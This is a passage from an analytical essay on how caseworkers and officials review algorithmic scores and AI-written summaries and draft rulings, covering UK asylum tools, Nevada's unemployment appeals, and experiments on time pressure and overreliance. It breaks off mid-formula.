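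A corrected score is still a forecast, so a caseworker who agrees with it may be wrong about the child. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because caseworkers could open the county's records and find the history that the software had lost. If the records themselves had been incomplete, or the model had given the history too little weight, caseworkers would have had much less evidence of a problem.

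Judges in Maryland handled similar mistakes less well, which suggests that professional experience alone does not protect officials from incorrect recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges were more likely to accept a mistakenly lenient recommendation for a violent offence than a mistakenly harsh one. According to Albright's summary of research on such mistakes, the errors affected actual sentences.

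Unlike Kentucky's overrides, Allegheny's did not widen racial gaps. After the county adopted the tool, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, the rate rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no apparent difference to how often caseworkers investigated such cases.

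It is less clear that these caseworkers were in a hurry. The hotline receives 15,000 calls a year, or about 41 a day, but without the number of caseworkers on duty, this doesn't show how long they spent on each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report minutes per call, and they give time to inspect the records as one likely reason for the good results. The hotline is therefore stronger evidence for the value of independent information than for what people can do in a few minutes.

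The researchers also point out that the tool showed a score without its inputs. If it had displayed them, caseworkers might have noticed the zeros, or might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Caseworkers had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced. Anyone who joined the hotline after August 2016 learned the job with the score already in use, and the study could not show whether they would catch the same mistakes.

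## Asylum claims and benefit appeals: AI-written summaries and draft rulings

Call screeners in Pittsburgh caught many wrong scores because they could open the county's records and see what the software had missed. In British asylum offices and at Nevada's unemployment agency, caseworkers now use software that summarizes the case record or drafts the ruling. Both agencies say that a person still makes the decision. But the software saves time by cutting some of the reading or writing that would expose a mistake.

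### A missing sentence leaves no gap

An asylum seeker might describe the protests he organised and mention, on page 31 of the interview transcript, that police detained his cousin when she flew home. A summary that covered the protests but omitted the cousin would still read well. A caseworker who doubts a C or a red rating can at least see the rating, but to notice this omission, the caseworker would have to read page 31 or remember the interview.

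Such an omission could decide the case, because British caseworkers must take every material fact into account. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers for the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, lists several ways a language model can omit such facts. Models may neglect the middle of a long text, rate relevance differently from people, and miss what a speaker only implies. The opinion relies partly on 2024 research into other kinds of text, such as short stories, so it doesn't show how often models make these errors with asylum interviews.

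The override rate is not useful for summaries, because a summary contains no recommendation to override. If a caseworker relies on a summary that leaves out a fact, no log will record the error. A draft ruling does contain a recommendation, but an official can agree with the result and still overlook a false statement in the reasons.

### What the Home Office tested

The Home Office has two AI tools for asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Their briefing calls for both to be suspended.

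The Home Office tried them out between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
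| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. Caseworkers logged the information themselves, and the department chose offices based on availability rather than how typical they were.

Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it. They withdrew 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. The 23 minutes also probably leaves out the specialists' time.

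The evaluation's reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups. They found a similar share satisfactory in each group and did not trace any of the failures to the summaries. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found about half the decisions satisfactory, chance alone could have produced or hidden a difference of about 11 percentage points. The barristers wanted a measure of how many relevant facts the summaries kept or lost, and the 9% is the closest available figure.

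None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since people who judged Amazon products with AI summaries also tended to underestimate how much the summaries affected their judgments. Only 26 users answered the survey, and about six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

More detail from the pilots is unlikely to appear soon. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold requested information about the evaluation.

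### What 23 minutes can pay for

*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to check the software's output against the original. Both could be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

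The barristers argue that the department's position is contradictory, because it is hard to see how the summary saves any time if caseworkers still read the whole transcript carefully. They conclude that caseworkers probably rely on the summary instead. This goes a little too far, because the summary could help someone read the transcript faster. Pilot users said it refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. But the pilot can't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages.

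The table compares the 23-minute saving reported from the pilot with the time that further checks would take. It assumes that a summary contains 20 factual statements, and that tracing each one to the transcript takes two minutes without a page reference or half a minute with one.

| Further check | Extra minutes | Left of the 23 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 20 statements without page references | 40 | −17 |
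| Trace 20 statements with page references | 10 | 13 |
| Spend as long on the transcript as caseworkers without the tool | 23 | 0 |

The first check, tracing the summary's statements back to the case file, takes more time than the summary saves. Page references would make it fast enough to be practical, but the designers left them out of the pilot version to keep it simple. Even with references, this check would only catch mistakes in what the summary contains. Finding something it left out, such as the cousin, would require reading the whole file, which could take up all the time saved.

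The barristers suggest replacing the summary with an index of, for example, the paragraphs where an applicant mentions torture. An index can also miss a passage, but the caseworker would still read the applicant's own words. They add that applicants or their advisers could correct a summary if they saw it before the decision. The applicant is most likely to notice that the cousin is missing, and asking him would take little of the caseworker's time. But the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses the tool, on the grounds that the caseworker must review the full transcript anyway.

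Policy search is easier to check. Pilot users reported that it provided sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, although the barristers had assumed that it gave no references either. The country notes are also public, so an applicant's lawyer can look up the same passage.

### Two-hour interviews and higher targets

In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes the offices that were adopting these tools. The inspection ran from June to December 2025.

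Asylum caseworkers have far more time per case than visa officers with daily targets. *The UK's asylum backlog* (Migration Observatory, 2026) reports that a 2022 pilot in Leeds raised output from 1.3 to 2.7 decisions a week per caseworker. Assuming a 37-hour week, even the faster rate allowed almost 14 hours per decision. Saving 23 minutes would cut that time by less than 3%.

Time pressure was greatest in the interview. Since 2023, caseworkers had been expected to finish the main interview in two hours, with up to 30 minutes more if a technical specialist approved. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey, only 9% agreed that two hours was enough. Inspectors found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. An internal Home Office review in autumn 2024 had found the same problems, and the reason given was lack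 of time. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 interviews could last up to three hours where necessary.

Inspectors also compared these interviews with earlier ones that had no time limit. In the period covered by the 2021 inspection, 2.1% of applicants' interviews had to be followed by another, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. This is some of the clearest evidence that short appointments harm the quality of an assessment, but the time limit was not the only change. In 2023, the Home Office had also quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job required, and had shortened their training. In the year or so to May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months.

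An AI-written summary can't add information that a rushed interview missed. If the caseworker never asks about relatives who went back to the applicant's home country, the transcript won't mention a cousin who did, and even an accurate summary will leave her out.

In July 2025 managers raised productivity targets, although none of the main offices was meeting the Home Office's quality target of at least 75% satisfactory decisions. In the year to October 2025, 54% were satisfactory by the inspectors' count and 62% by the department's own. Reviewers judged that most of the unsatisfactory decisions had the right outcome and that 6% of all decisions were probably wrong. *A quick one from me on the stats*, in the immigration newsletter thoughtsonimmigration, finds this assessment too generous because applicants won 39% of the asylum appeals that tribunals decided between July and September 2025.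 The two figures aren't directly comparable, since tribunals see only the refusals that people contest, sometimes with new evidence. Still, the pilots' finding that the tools did no harm relied on the same scoring system.

In the survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers put quantity first, and 2% said quality. Senior managers told inspectors that both mattered equally.

### Who uses the tools now

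Policy search reached every asylum office by July 2025. In that month's survey, 38% of caseworkers said they had used it, six people had used the summary tool, and 56% had used no AI. Among those who gave an opinion, 40% agreed that the AI tools they had used made them more productive and 28% disagreed. These responses are less favourable than the 37 minutes in the pilot would suggest, though some of these people had used other software.

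Inspectors also found that some caseworkers had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. The inspection did not establish why the caseworkers used these tools, though time pressure may have contributed.

In an answer dated 28 April 2026, Norris said the summary tool had become operational the day before, but in another answer of the same date he called it "not yet fully operational". An MP had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, routine quality checks and a feedback system that the department was still setting up. He did not mention specialists reading each summary first, as they had in the pilot. The error rates he had given Parliament a week earlier were still those from 2024.

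Routine quality checks cover 2% of decisions, so they would catch few bad summaries. If 9% of summaries are still faulty, 90 of every 1,000 cases would have a faulty summary, and reviewers would see about two of them. Reviewers would also be scoring the decision, and might not compare the summary with the transcript. The error rate may be lower by now, but the department has published no newer figure. There is also no public count of how many claims involve AI, according to The Independent's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*.

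The government defends the tools by arguing that delay is harmful too. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision on their asylum claim. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, argued that AI would help stop people being left in limbo at public expense. The barristers accept that making long transcripts easier to read could also improve decisions, since tired readers miss things. But a quick, unsound refusal only moves the wait to the appeal stage, where EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* (2025) reports an average wait of nearly 50 weeks.

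### Nevada: a ruling in five minutes

Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), uses AI at a later stage, to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. After an official called an appeals referee holds a hearing, a Google system now reads the transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the written ruling that the referee issues.

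By 2023 DETR had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals left over from the pandemic. People who wait months for benefits can fall behind on rent, mortgages and credit cards. DETR argued that it couldn't easily hire enough referees to clear the backlog because the job requires specialist legal knowledge. Writing a ruling took three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, and officials said AI could produce one in five minutes.

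The referee has to review each draft before signing it. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that a referee who disagrees must revise the draft, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but like the Polish ministry's logging of changes, it may also discourage referees from disagreeing.

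Estimates of how long the review takes in Nevada's unemployment appeals have grown. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, estimated three to five minutes and noted that referees had attended the hearing and knew what to look for. By March 2026, a spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

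Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only "if the review is very cursory". She may well be right about simple cases. Stanfield said a very simple ruling takes 15 minutes to write by hand, so a 10-minute review of an AI draft would save only five minutes, and a 30-minute review would take 15 minutes longer than writing the ruling by hand.

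An average case leaves much more time for checking. Suppose the hearing lasted two hours, people spoke 150 words a minute and the referee reads 250 words a minute. Reading the whole transcript would take 72 minutes, so the referee would save up to 108 minutes of the usual three hours, less any time spent on the documents and on corrections. Nevada could therefore require a full check in many cases and still speed up its rulings, because much of the time saved is writing time. The Home Office tool saves reading time, so reading everything in full can cancel its benefit.

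But 10 to 30 minutes is not enough for a full check. In half an hour, the same referee could read the transcript of about 50 minutes of a hearing, and hearings can last up to five hours. The referee would have to rely on memory and notes for the rest. Writing a ruling is also a check, because a referee who has to support each finding may discover that the evidence isn't there, while someone editing a fluent draft has less reason to look for it.

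Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, warned that if the software invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the claimant may be unable to get it overturned. In cases that depend on questions of fact, a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's.

The contract required at least 90% of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, though the agency wanted to do somewhat better. A system that just met that standard could still get 100 of every 1,000 appeals wrong, and the referees would have to find those errors. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong state law or failed to use all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both faults.

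### Since the launch

DETR's early claims of success need some caution. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, says the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%, and Stanfield spoke in May 2025 as if referees were already using it. But in March 2026 the agency was still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, so the 75% probably comes from tests. The tool also can't explain most of the fall in the backlog, which according to Sewell was already below 5,000 in 2024, before the launch.

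The agency has since started using the tool. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, argues that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will seem to be slowing down a process designed for speed. This incentive to approve drafts is plausible, but the piece offers no evidence from referees.

Such evidence may not exist yet. Lyle (2026), in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI*, reported in September that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or whether automation bias had occurred. State senator Dina Neal wants to know how often an error needed a human response and didn't get one. She is backing an oversight bill for the legislative session beginning in February 2027, and has said she will ask for an audit if agencies reply that everything is fine.

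## Experiments that cut or add time for review

None of the agencies described so far changed only the time per case. Croydon's visa caseworkers got about two more minutes for each green application, but the Home Office also changed the tool. In an experiment, researchers can give people the same kind of cases and advice and vary only the time. They also know which advice is wrong, so they can measure accuracy and overreliance separately, which is useful because the two do not always change together.

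### A clock on the screen

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked paid participants from the research recruitment website Prolific to prescribe medicine to imaginary sick aliens. For each alien, participants saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so on its own it would have averaged 0.70.

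Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers. Participants could keep working past 60 seconds, so this clock was more like a daily target than the end of an appointment.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with the clocks and some without. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants followed.

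| Advice | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

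Among people who saw the advice straight away, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. Of every 100 recommendations, 40 were wrong or inferior, and these participants followed about 16 of those 40 without time pressure and 24 with it. Their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, partly because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. An agency that tracked only average accuracy could miss a similar rise in uncorrected mistakes.

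Relying on the advice was reasonable, though. Without any advice, time pressure cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51. Immediate advice raised the score by 0.11 without time pressure and by 0.23 with it.

The smaller experiment had a less clear result. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. Overreliance on immediate advice was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. After working with the clocks, participants kept up the quick pace without them. Caseworkers used to clearing a file in five minutes might likewise keep doing so after their agency allows ten, although a habit formed in a 20-minute experiment is weak evidence of how long an office habit would last.

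There is also some evidence from professionals. When Rosbach and colleagues put their 28 pathology experts under time pressure, the weight the experts gave to the software's estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54. If an expert's own estimate was 60% and the software's was 20%, the final answer would fall from about 41% to about 38%. This shift is small and reflects reliance on both good and bad advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that seems to describe the same tests, reports that the experts' confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale. Hurried reviewers may therefore not notice that they are relying more on the software.

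Checking whether two photographs show the same person is the task closest to a public official's job. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Prolific participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

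The system's advice improved accuracy at every speed, and helped most when participants had seen the faces only briefly. But participants were less accurate on average than the system alone. When the system was wrong, its verdict made their answers less accurate at all three speeds. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts per speed, so the experiment is better evidence of how good advice helps than of how time affects whether people catch errors. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were too small to rule out chance.

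### Why hurried people sometimes ignore advice

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two periods that other experiments often combine. Participants had one period to look at a case before giving a first answer, and another to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the first period on reliance varied by task. Shortening the second usually made participants follow the advice less, and participants tended to stick to their first answers.

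Hurried people may do whatever takes the least work, which would explain these results. Copying the advice is easiest when it is on the screen from the start, but people who have already answered can more easily keep their answer than read the advice and compare it with their own reasoning. The face-matching participants had also answered first, but a two-second glance gave them little reason to trust their answer. The time limit applied to looking at the faces, so they could still consider the advice.

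Austrian and British caseworkers would normally have had the score before they formed a view, so time pressure should make them agree with it more often. For Kentucky's judges, it was probably easiest to keep to their old habits.

The best moment to show advice may also depend on how much time people have. In one experiment, 393 people had to reach a reasoned decision from a set of documents. Access to a language model from the start improved their performance when time was short and harmed it when time was sufficient. Starting without the model had the opposite effect. Asking caseworkers to think for themselves first may therefore work badly in the offices where they are most rushed.

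### From 10 seconds to 25

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra time makes people rely less on advice from software. The researchers asked 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers told them the software was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases.

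Participants then judged 36 more students with the software's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. In each block, the researchers reversed two correct predictions. They chose students whose results were moderately hard to predict, so that a participant who had learned the task had a fair chance of noticing the error. These reversals helped lower the advice's accuracy to 58.3%.

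Participants rejected 48% of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. This is some of the most direct evidence that extra time itself can reduce overreliance, although it comes from only 47 people, who each saw eight of these errors.

The overall accuracy implies that about seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong, but participants disagreed with only about 10% of the 28, however long they had. Extra time helped participants catch mistakes that they knew enough to recognise.

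### More time for uncertain cases

Few agencies can give every case two and a half times as long. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving more time to cases in which the software is unsure and less to the rest. If a share *s* of cases is uncertain, the two time limits must satisfy

s × t(uncertain) + (1 − s) × t(confident) = average time per case.

An adviser who averages ten minutes per client could give 20 minutes to the fifth of clients for whom the software's predictions are least certain and 7.5 to everyone else. This rule is optimal only if extra time improves decisions in the uncertain cases but not in the rest. It also depends on the software accurately flagging the predictions that are likely to be wrong.

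The researchers tested the idea on 479 people with the same student task. The software used seven facts about each student and the participants saw ten, so they could contribute something beyond the software's advice. Half of the 40 cases were uncertain, and the advice was about 60% accurate overall. The last column covers only the uncertain cases in which the software was wrong.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, uncertain and wrong advice |
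|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 on average | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| 25 if uncertain, 10 if confident | 17.5 on average | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the software's confidence shown | 17.5 on average | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the uncertain cases had almost no effect on its own. When participants could also see whether the software's confidence was low or high, they corrected more of its mistakes on those cases, but the experiment can't show whether the label would have worked without the extra time. Even this group recovered less than a third of the accuracy that people lost on uncertain cases by seeing the wrong advice. Overall accuracy was practically the same in every group.

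Participants who got more time for uncertain cases without being told why also agreed less often with the software's confident predictions, 84% of the time compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. The researchers suspect that spending longer on the uncertain cases made the software look worse than it was. An agency that varied appointment lengths in this way would probably need to tell caseworkers why.

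Croydon's visa targets followed a similar principle, since caseworkers had three times as long for red files as for green ones. The colours rated risk rather than uncertainty, but about half of red applications ended in refusal, so red files were also the hardest to predict. If an algorithm rated someone high-risk with high confidence, Rastogi's rule would give that person the short appointment, with less chance of correcting a mistake.

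### Waiting, or answering first

An agency can also delay showing the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of doing this with 199 Mechanical Turk participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

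Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others worked under one of three rules:

- They waited 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.
- They gave their own answer, saw the suggestion and could then change the answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Under the three rules combined, the figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of those cases. So the rules reduced overreliance, but people still did better on those meals without the AI.

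Across all meals, accuracy in finding the ingredient was 56% with immediate advice and 57% under the rules. Since the rules helped when the AI was wrong, participants must have done slightly worse under them when it was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found a similar trade-off. People who took longer over their decisions rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, although they chose how long to take, so time may not have been the cause. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice does more harm, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

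The experiment found no clear difference between the three rules, but this does not show that a 30-second wait works as well as answering first. Participants rated the designs with rules as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted those designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chose software based on caseworkers' preferences could end up with the version that misled them most.

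The benefit was also uneven. Among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be due to chance.

Answering before seeing the advice adds time mainly when people are in a hurry. In Swaroop's larger experiment, participants with a clock took 55 seconds per puzzle if they answered first and 41 if they saw the advice immediately, about a third longer. Answering first reduced overreliance from 59% to 44%, but the two groups' scores were too close to tell apart. Without the clock, the groups took about the same time. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two orders for reading X-rays and, by Swaroop's account, also found no difference in time. Swaroop and colleagues cite it for another possible drawback of answering first, that experts who have already worked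 out an answer may pay less attention to correct advice.

It may be unnecessary to ask everyone to answer before seeing the advice. In Swaroop's experiments, people who over-relied on advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, though personality questions hardly predicted who would over-rely. Under time pressure, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first. The rest did about equally well either way. These results came from exploring the data afterwards, so they need a separate test before an agency relies on them.

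### Turning a wait into a review window

A public office could adapt these ideas as a review window, a period reserved for examining a case before a decision takes effect. The working day would need to include time for it. Croydon's 2017 target of 75 green files allowed 5.6 minutes for each file in a seven-hour day. A 30-second wait before the colour appeared would have used 37.5 minutes of that day. The target would have had to fall to about 69 to avoid shortening the review. At 75, the wait would have come out of the 5.6 minutes.

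What caseworkers can do during the wait matters as much as its length. Buçinca's participants could see the meal while they waited and form their own view. A visa caseworker with the application open could do the same, but one looking at a loading screen would probably check email. The participants also saw a message about processing when the suggestion was already available, so an agency would have to word its own message honestly.

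Longer windows might solve a different problem by giving reviewers time to get missing information. A rule that held refusals for a day could have helped British visa caseworkers who were waiting for an employer's reply, though applicants would have waited longer. None of these experiments tested a delay of more than 30 seconds, so the argument for holding refusals for a day depends on what caseworkers could find out in that time.

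### Fewer clients per caseworker

The Austrian employment service tested a larger increase in time before it introduced its score. In 2015, one of its Vienna offices sent clients born from January to March to a department with about 100 clients per caseworker. Everyone else went to a department that began the year with about 260, slightly more than the 234 per counsellor in Poland's job centres. Birth month has little to do with a person's chances of finding work, so the assignment was nearly random.

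Clients in the better-staffed department had two-thirds more contacts with caseworkers and received more than twice as many job proposals. Within a year, the share who had left unemployment was 7.7 percentage points higher than in the other department. Most of the difference came from people who found jobs, but 3 points came from people who stopped looking for work. For women and foreigners, the only lasting effect was more time outside the labour force. The extra staff and programmes cost about €390 per client, and the state recovered that and another €1,075 through lower benefits and higher taxes and contributions.

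So more staff can pay for themselves, which weakens the argument that public offices can't afford longer reviews. But the trial took place before the service had a score, so it can't show whether caseworkers with more time would have questioned one. Caseworkers also spent some of the time on monitoring, as shown by a rise of 3.7 percentage points in the share of clients who lost benefits for breaking job-search rules. A client who fears a sanction may be less willing to mention a sick parent or a debt that would reveal a mistake in the score.

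German evidence points the same way. *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* examines a large pilot in which employment offices took on more caseworkers. Unemployment spells became shorter and more people returned to work. The offices also imposed more sanctions and reported more new vacancies. The researchers compared these offices with similar ones instead of assigning them at random, so other local differences could explain part of the result. Like the Vienna trial, the pilot did not examine how caseworkers review scores.

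### A forecast that moved effort to easier cases

A trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave caseworkers a forecast without changing how much time they had. Arni and Körtner studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. At the first meeting, caseworkers recorded details such as the jobseeker's motivation and the quality of their applications. For the trial, they also estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The software then made a forecast for every jobseeker but showed it to the caseworker for only a random half of them.

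The canton wanted caseworkers to move their own estimates toward the prediction and then give more help to people who seemed likely to stay unemployed longer.

Caseworkers did nearly the opposite. They became more likely to meet people with short predicted unemployment a second time within a month, and these people left unemployment faster. Sanctions, programme places and the number of required job applications hardly changed. Caseworkers who did not see the predictions did not favour people they expected to find work soon, so an existing habit of choosing easy clients does not explain the result.

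Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were avoiding blame. If the software predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 120, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. If it predicts 250 days, the same outcome looks like a success. In Kentucky, judges could shift some of the blame for their decisions onto a recommendation, whereas in Fribourg a forecast may have made it easier to blame the caseworker. However, the trial did not vary what supervisors could see, so this explanation remains an inference.

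The predictions were also poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Still, when a prediction differed from the caseworker's estimate, it differed in the right direction about 60% of the time. Caseworkers' later estimates moved only modestly toward the software's, but the service collected these about three months after the first meeting, when caseworkers had learned much else about their clients. The trial therefore can't show whether anyone scrutinised a prediction when it appeared. But it does show that a weak forecast can change how caseworkers divide their time, so an agency that adds review time should not assume caseworkers will spend it on the people whose scores are most likely to be wrong.

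### From online participants to public officials

Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from people who spent less than an hour on unfamiliar puzzles for about $10 an hour. They had no supervisor, backlog or client in front of them. Many experiments also used advice that was wrong far more often than a score used by a public agency should be. Rastogi's participants saw a wrong prediction in about four cases out of ten, which gave them many chances to become suspicious. A caseworker who sees a wrong score in one case out of ten may be less alert.

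Professionals seem to rely on advice somewhat less than laypeople. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific participants on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors still answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. In some other conditions, including when the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not clearly differ.

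Experience does not remove the effect of haste. Hua and colleagues cite research in which professional facial examiners, like novices, were less accurate when they saw faces for two seconds instead of 30. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that emergency medicine providers, who train for quick decisions, often rely on mental shortcuts. Higher stakes may not help much. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* took longer when more depended on the answer, but if anything they tended to follow wrong advice more.

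The direction of these effects is probably more likely to hold in public offices than their size. A caseworker who sees a score first and has little time is likely to rely on it more, as participants in the alien-doctor task and the pathologists did. But the effect of going from 10 to 25 seconds in a student prediction task gives no reliable estimate of the effect of going from 5 to 12 minutes in a job centre. Caseworkers can use the extra minutes to ask a question or telephone an employer, which online participants could not do, but they can also spend them on the previous client's paperwork instead of the review.

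## Written reasons: who must explain, and when

A reasons requirement makes caseworkers record why they accepted or rejected a score. It costs less than hiring more caseworkers, but they usually have to write the reasons during the same appointment. Its effect on a hurried caseworker depends largely on which decision they have to explain. Poland's job centres required a justification only when a caseworker changed a profile, and a British immigration enforcement tool apparently works similarly.

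### Three minutes out of ten

Suppose a caseworker has ten minutes per case and an explanation takes three minutes to write. In a seven-hour day, the caseworker would handle 42 cases, say rejecting the score in four and accepting it in 38. The agency can require written reasons only for rejecting the score, only for accepting it, for both, or for neither.

| Reasons required for | Writing time to agree | Writing time to disagree | Writing per day | Quickest answer when time runs out |
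|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | Either |
| Rejecting only | 0 min | 3 min | 12 min | Accept |
| Accepting only | 3 min | 0 min | 114 min | Reject |
| Both | 3 min | 3 min | 126 min | Neither |

To save time, an agency might ask caseworkers for reasons only when they reject a score. Because caseworkers accept most scores, explaining only the rejections takes 12 minutes a day, while explaining every decision takes more than two hours. An agency that wanted reasons for every decision and a full ten minutes of examination would have to allow 13 minutes per case and cut the daily target from 42 cases to 32.

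But the quicker rule has a less visible drawback. In a ten-minute consultation, a caseworker who finds an error in the eighth minute doesn't have the three minutes needed to write reasons. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, caseworkers would find 86% of errors in ten minutes and 75% in seven. So in about 11 of every 100 cases with a wrong score, the caseworker would notice the error too late to record a disagreement.

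Requiring reasons for both answers also leaves seven minutes to look for errors, but the caseworker no longer saves time by agreeing. Writing reasons might make the caseworker search better. To make up for the three lost minutes, it would have to cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to three and a half.

The rules also change what a caseworker should do when unsure. Suppose the caseworker regards a mistake in either direction as equivalent to ten minutes of trouble, and thinks the score is wrong with probability p. If only rejection needs a reason, it is worth rejecting the score when

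10p > 10(1 − p) + 3,

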